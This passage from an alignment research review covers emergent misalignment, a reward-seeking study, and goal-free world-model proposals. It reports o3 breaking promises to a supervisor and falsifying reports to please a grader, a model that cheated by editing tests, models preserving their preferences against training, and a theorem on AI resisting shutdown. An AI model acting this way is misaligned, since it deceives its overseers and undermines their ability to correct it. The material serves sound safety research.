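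These directions give researchers more control over preferences than anyone achieved in the Craftax agent. But they adjust a whole character, while an operator usually wants to change one preference and keep the others. *Story Imprinting* found that human characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant even when models were fine-tuned only on third-person stories about those characters.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the explanation in terms of characters, arguing that researchers should treat the effect as ordinary generalisation from training data and stop anthropomorphising the models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment varies across questions, and that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict where it will appear. This fits either explanation, but shows that the side effects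 depend on what the model was like before fine-tuning.

Researchers also disagree about how easily developers can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues restored alignment by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. They reproduced the original effect, but most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length. A quick repair may therefore partly reflect a change in style.

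Even successful narrow training changes how a model processes unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write text that resembled the fine-tuning data. This could help an auditor discover what a model was trained to do, but it's further evidence that narrow training has effects outside its intended domain.

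### Redirecting a model that wants to please its grader

A preference for doing whatever the grader rewards is much easier to redirect. A model with this goal will be honest if it believes that the grader rewards honesty. If it comes to believe that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, it will lie when lying gets the task done. Its behaviour then has a new target, though its underlying goal is the same. The active inference agent on the frozen lake was similar, since moving the Frisbee changed its route but not its goal.

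*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this property to test for such a goal. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what a grader rewards guide its behaviour. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking, because a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the developers' intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

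Changing only the belief about the grader isn't enough either. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and adopts it, it may have inferred that users like it too. The researchers therefore set the two against each other:

1. They generate thousands of articles, memos and other documents, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
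2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents. The documents describe only what each party wants, so the model has no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.
3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

If f is the behaviour, the measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the other party prefers f)

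A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its work only by using it. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one wanting honesty and the other a finished task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often the model broke its promise:

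| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its word even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

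The team also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little, so the later model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

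To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. They also applied the method to a version that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. Its average grader gap for one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

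The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model, and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents might also have changed more than the intended beliefs. But the pattern is hard to explain if the late model's goal was simply to be honest or to obey OpenAI's leadership.

An operator could redirect such a model without showing it any examples of the new behaviour. This ease is also dangerous, because anything else that changes the model's beliefs about the grader would redirect it too, including its own mistakes. If the model concludes that nobody is grading it, its goal no longer specifies what to do. Højmark and colleagues also worry that safety training could teach a reward-seeking model what the grader wants in particular situations without changing the model's preferences.

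A model may also seek the grader's approval to protect some other goal from modification, and the test can't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake. Some models have acted to preserve their preferences during training, as the theoretical argument for goal preservation predicts. The researchers are unsure whether their method will work on more capable models, which might recognize a planted belief and hide the preferences it was meant to reveal.

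## Proposals to build a world model with no goals of its own

Language models learn possible goals and knowledge from the same text, and developers then find the two hard to separate. Four proposals aim to keep them separate from the start. Two call for a predictor with no goal, and two for an agent whose goal people can read and replace. Their advocates hope that people could inspect a system's knowledge without first working out its goals, replace a wrong goal without making the system less competent, or use its predictions with no agent involved.

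### A world model written as readable code

Thane Ruthenis argued in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that an advanced AI will keep its world model in a separate module with a consistent format. An AI that plays chess against someone while arguing with them would miss useful information if it modeled the game and the conversation separately, because the argument may distract the opponent and the opponent's moves may reveal how they think. A planner also can't know in advance which facts a goal will require, so it needs access to all of them. If many parts of the AI look up concepts in the same world model, that model needs a stable format. Researchers who decoded the format could read the whole model.

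They could then find a concept in the model and use it as the target for Wentworth's retargeted search. They could also keep only the world model and train a new policy on it. The new policy would inherit none of the old policy's goals. Or they could study the world model without any policy.

There is little evidence for this picture in current networks. After the editing method ROME changes a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model gives the new location when asked about the tower but doesn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. If the model had a single shared entry for Rome, the edit would have changed both answers. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have partly overlooked the module and that it may become worthwhile only in more capable systems.

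Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) aims for a process that outputs a world model as code, and no longer relies on a network to develop such a module. People could search the code for knowledge such as how to align an AI or enhance human intelligence. The main idea is compression. Suppose it takes 100 lines of code to describe an oak, and 95 apply to every oak. Describing a thousand oaks separately takes 100,000 lines, but defining "oak" once and adding five lines per tree takes 5,095. The shortest description of a large body of data should therefore state each shared fact once, at the most general level where it holds.

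If the process measures length in a language such as Python, neural networks are at a disadvantage, because the code would have to list every parameter separately. The process might find a more compact language than Python, but it would have to define that language in Python first. Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to consist of simple steps, which readers could follow one at a time.

The process must learn abstractions from many samples, and Ruthenis considers the theory for this well developed. It must also recognise a known abstraction in unfamiliar data and sort raw data into suitable samples. Learning and sorting depend on each other, since learning an abstraction requires samples of it, and finding samples requires knowing what to look for. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas about the sorting and has not built a working system. A commenter who works on program induction, the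 automatic construction of programs from data, thought the theory showed at most that a readable world model might be possible in principle.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal argument that such a predictor is unlikely to develop hidden goals.

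The argument depends on two changes to ordinary training. First, the training data separate facts from claims. If an author wrote X, the system records "the author wrote X" and treats "X is true" as one possible explanation. It then treats a story about a machine that fights to survive as evidence about what people write, rather than as behavior to imitate. This addresses the worry that predicting text teaches a network to simulate characters with goals.

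Second, training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. Rewarding accuracy alone wouldn't stop the predictor from steering events, because some forecasts are self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Suppose that forecasting a 70% chance of a rise makes a rise 70% likely, and that the same holds for any forecast between 25% and 75%. A predictor could then drive the number towards 10 without losing accuracy, by forecasting a likely rise whenever the number is below 10 and a likely fall whenever it is above.

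The paper's condition, consequence invariance, requires the predictor to treat equivalent futures alike. Up and down are mirror images in this world, so a predictor that pushes the number up at −3 must push it down equally hard at 3. A predictor aiming for 10 would push up at both, which violates the condition. A predictor that meets the condition could still steer the number to zero, because pushing toward zero from either side is symmetric. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyse.

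Separate code, called the scaffold, handles any actions, such as searching a database. It includes a guardrail, which asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. Suppose the probabilities are 2% and 1%. The guardrail compares their log-odds:

ln(0.02 / 0.98) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.70

If the designers have set the limit at 0.5, the system withholds the answer.

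A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail still raises the log-odds of the harm by more than an agreed amount. The main theorem is

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised predictors with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 0.1%.

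Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. For example, a chatbot might gradually damage the mental health of 100 users, with the guardrail wrongly approving 100 critical replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They offer this number only as an illustration, and it is doubtful that the mistakes would be independent. A single false belief, such as that gradual persuasion is harmless, could lead a predictor to make all 10,000 at once. In their appendix, they accept that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the relevant errors lie in directions that the training loss doesn't constrain. Nobody can yet calculate C or R for a real system. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is large, but failing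 to find any wouldn't prove that it is small.

LawZero now has substantial funding but has reported no performance results for a Scientist AI predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates facts from claims must do but don't give a complete algorithm. An experiment on LawZero's research page found that language models can detect disturbances to their own activations, but it didn't test the new design. In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero intends to use for training and evaluating core components. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the governments of Canada and Germany have provided LawZero with CAN$300 million.

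*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a long-term plan to train from scratch both the world model and the component that answers questions. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics worry the approach could arrive too late to matter, because leading models are advancing fast and are so expensive to match.

### Replaceable tasks and fixed guardrails

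Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an agent whose goals are specified in a separate cost module. As in PLDM, a planner uses the world model to search for the actions with the lowest cost. Some costs are hard-wired, so training can't change them. The critic, a trained part of the module, estimates how large those costs will be in the future. In later talks, LeCun has called the approach objective-driven AI and distinguished the task, which users can change, from guardrail costs, which they can't.

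Suppose an office robot has to deliver a coffee. A route through a crowded corridor has a task cost of 4 and a guardrail cost of 10, because the robot might spill the coffee on someone. A longer, empty route has a task cost of 6 and a guardrail cost of 0. The robot takes the longer route because its total cost is 6, compared with 14 for the crowded corridor. If a user then asks it to fetch a parcel, the task cost changes but the guardrail cost still applies.

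The best argument for this design is that the planner applies the guardrail to every plan it considers. Fine-tuning a language model to refuse dangerous requests only makes refusal more likely, and a clever prompt may get around it. PLDM and V-JEPA 2-AC demonstrate that the planning loop works. But in their tests, both planned by minimizing the distance to a target, so their results don't show how well guardrails would work.

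The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun's paper leaves the hardest part unsolved, which is determining which costs would make a powerful agent safe. A cost for distance is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one for harm to people in general. A measurable substitute, such as how often people smile, would give the agent a reason to produce smiles by any available means. Hard-wiring a cost keeps it fixed even if it is wrong.

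Even a well-chosen guardrail can only score what the model predicts. If the robot's model doesn't represent a person standing behind a door, the guardrail adds no penalty to the route through that door.

### Beliefs and preferences written as sentences

The active inference agent on the frozen lake kept its goal in a table of probabilities. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes replacing such tables with sentences that a language model writes and interprets. For puzzles in which a program transforms coloured grids, a belief might be that rotating a pattern preserves its structure, and a preference might be to find the simplest solution that passes every test. An operator could read both and rewrite the preference without changing the belief.

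The system would consist of many such agents in a hierarchy. Higher agents would pass preferences down to lower ones, with human values at the top, and lower agents would report prediction errors back up. To choose a plan, an agent would reason in words about two equivalent formulas for expected free energy until both led to the same ranking of plans.

Wen describes the work as conceptual and reports no experiments. The proposed tests would use the grid puzzles to measure how agents respond to correction partway through a task and how far they drift from their original constraints.

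The sentences may not contain all of the system's goals, because the language model that interprets them has dispositions of its own. For example, no written list of preferences would have revealed GPT-4o's emergent misalignment. The design also lets a high-level agent create new agents with different preferences when the system gets stuck, so people would not write every goal. Wen expects competition among the agents to encourage them to gather resources and preserve themselves, and relies on written preferences and records of past performance to limit this.

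Other active inference researchers treat preferences as part of the agent's world model instead of separating the two. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) use a world model that describes how things should behave from the agent's point of view. They suggest aligning an agent by having it infer other people's world models, including their preferences, and then act to fulfil those preferences. The agent would then learn its goal, so correcting the goal would mean correcting the agent's beliefs about people.

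The four designs differ as follows:

| Design | What it keeps apart | Who supplies the goal | How people check the model | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone world model | The model and any agent | Nobody | By reading the code | Theory for part of the process |
| Scientist AI | The predictor and the code that acts | Designers, through the scaffold | By reading its explanations and testing its forecasts | A formal safety argument |
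| Objective-driven AI | The world model and the costs | Users set the task, designers set the guardrails | By comparing predictions with results | Planners tested without guardrails |
| Language-mediated active inference | Beliefs and preferences | People at the top, higher agents below them | By reading the sentences | A concept |

### Choosing what to learn without a goal

A commenter on Ruthenis's agenda doubted that anyone could build a very good world model without an agent, because there is no end of things to find out. Someone interested in wrinkled shirts, for example, could study whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool creases. A system without goals has no basis for choosing which facts are worth the effort. The large amount of experience that reward-free exploration needs in the worst case also supports this doubt.

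Ruthenis replied that people can make the choice by assembling data about the subject they want to understand. The model also doesn't need to store every possible invention, because a human operator can combine its concepts when needed, just as a person can imagine a triangular light bulb without having stored the idea. This works for questions that existing data can answer, but if the answer requires a new experiment, someone still has to decide which one to run.

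Bengio and colleagues would leave such decisions to the scaffold or to people. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, they want it judged only by whether it improves the predictor's fit to its data. That gives the component a goal, though a much narrower one than changing the world. They also rule out training the predictor on the results of its own actions, so the system would lack the feedback that taught other agents to explore.

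Another commenter on the *Research Agenda* pointed out that even a world model with no goals of its own has to include people to be accurate, because they shape most of what anyone can observe. A simulated agent might realise it was in a simulation and try to influence whoever was running it. Ruthenis's main answer is to leave agents out of the data, since a model of physics and biology might be enough to develop medical treatments. The commenter thought agents had influenced nearly all recorded observations, except perhaps those of basic physics, and that leaving them out would make the model unreliable.

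Bengio and colleagues include agents in their world model, and argue that predicting a schemer's behaviour is different from scheming. The distinction depends partly on how people connect the system to the world. For example, a program that only rates chess moves becomes a player when a short loop plays its highest-rated move. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agents.

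Bengio intends to train an agent on top of the honest predictor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the same kind of mathematics could be used to do this with similar guarantees, but the published theorem covers only the predictor.

### Reading a model that knows a great deal

A model in a readable format can still be large. One commenter cited a 2006 proof by Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, that more powerful predictors have to be more complex. Ruthenis answered that people can still find their way around a complex model. Nobody can hold all of Wikipedia in mind, but readers can look up an article and follow its links. This comparison works for looking up a known topic, but it is less reassuring for a safety check, because the dangerous part may be in an article nobody thought to open.

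In Scientist AI, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that support an answer, and the predictor assigns each a probability. For a mathematical conjecture, the statements might form a proof sketch. Training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system may withhold what it knows but won't lie. The Scientist AI paper accepts that the network could still contain beliefs that it can't express in sentences.

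People who read a world model must also decide whether it is true. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) considers world models that language models write for situations involving several people. A program can check that the probabilities add up to one and that every state can be reached, but it can't compare the model with a correct one, because none is available in realistic cases. The paper treats this as a safety problem, since even a readable model may leave someone out, and an AI that tries to preserve people's choices can protect only the people and options its model includes.

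### Who sets the target

A system that accepts any goal can be given a harmful one. In PLDM's chase test, a single minus sign reversed the goal, and an intruder could make the same edit deliberately or an engineer could make it by mistake. Keeping the world model separate would not reduce the harm, because the agent would still use all its knowledge to pursue the bad goal.

The proposals mostly leave misuse to other safeguards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse. Wen suggests access controls and encryption to stop attackers from changing an agent's preferences. Ruthenis accepts that a sufficiently powerful compression algorithm could help people build dangerous agents, and would share the details only with trusted researchers. A commenter replied that AI companies quickly combined the last comparable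 breakthrough, the transformer, with reinforcement learning, and have a poor record of keeping such promises.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Even a well-meaning operator may choose a goal that makes an agent seek power. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli linked this risk to retargetability in their 2022 paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an AI can let its operators switch it off, or it can stay on and do one of two jobs. A goal assigns the values 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes, and the AI picks the outcome with the highest value. There are six possible goals:

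| Value of being off | Value of job 1 | Value of job 2 | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Lets itself be switched off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Lets itself be switched off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stays on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stays on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stays on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stays on |

Twice as many goals lead the AI to stay on as to turn off. Each of the top two goals becomes one of the others if you swap the values of "off" and job 1, and a different one if you swap the values of "off" and job 2. With 1,000 possible jobs, the ratio would be 1,000 to 1.

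The theorem generalises this counting to any procedure that chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B, according to adjustable parameters such as a reward function. Suppose that whenever the parameters make the procedure favour A, n different rearrangements of them make it favour B, and that these rearrangements never produce the same parameter setting twice. Then, among all the rearrangements of any given parameters, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. Here, seeking power means choosing the larger set, which keeps more outcomes available.

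The result covers agents that choose perfectly, agents that choose better outcomes more often, and agents that settle for any outcome above a threshold. But it applies only if rearranging the parameters can redirect the choice, which is what designers of retargetable systems want.

One reply is that operators don't pick goals at random. The theorem counts every rearrangement equally, however likely people are to choose it, so it can't be used to predict what an AI will do with a particular goal. Operators who want an AI to accept being switched off can choose one of the top two rows. The count is more worrying for goals that people write while thinking only about the job.

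A fixed guardrail can also break the theorem's assumption. If the designers subtract 10 from the value of staying on, whatever the goal, the AI lets itself be switched off in all six cases, however the values are rearranged. This guardrail would make the AI useless, because it would never do either job. A useful one would have to penalise resisting shutdown without penalising ordinary work, so its designers would face Byrnes's question of how to write the cost.

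The theorem applies to systems that choose between outcomes. A standalone world model does not choose, and Scientist AI's training is meant to prevent its predictor from choosing. Once someone adds a planner that accepts different goals, the theorem can apply to the combined system, even if the world model has no goals.
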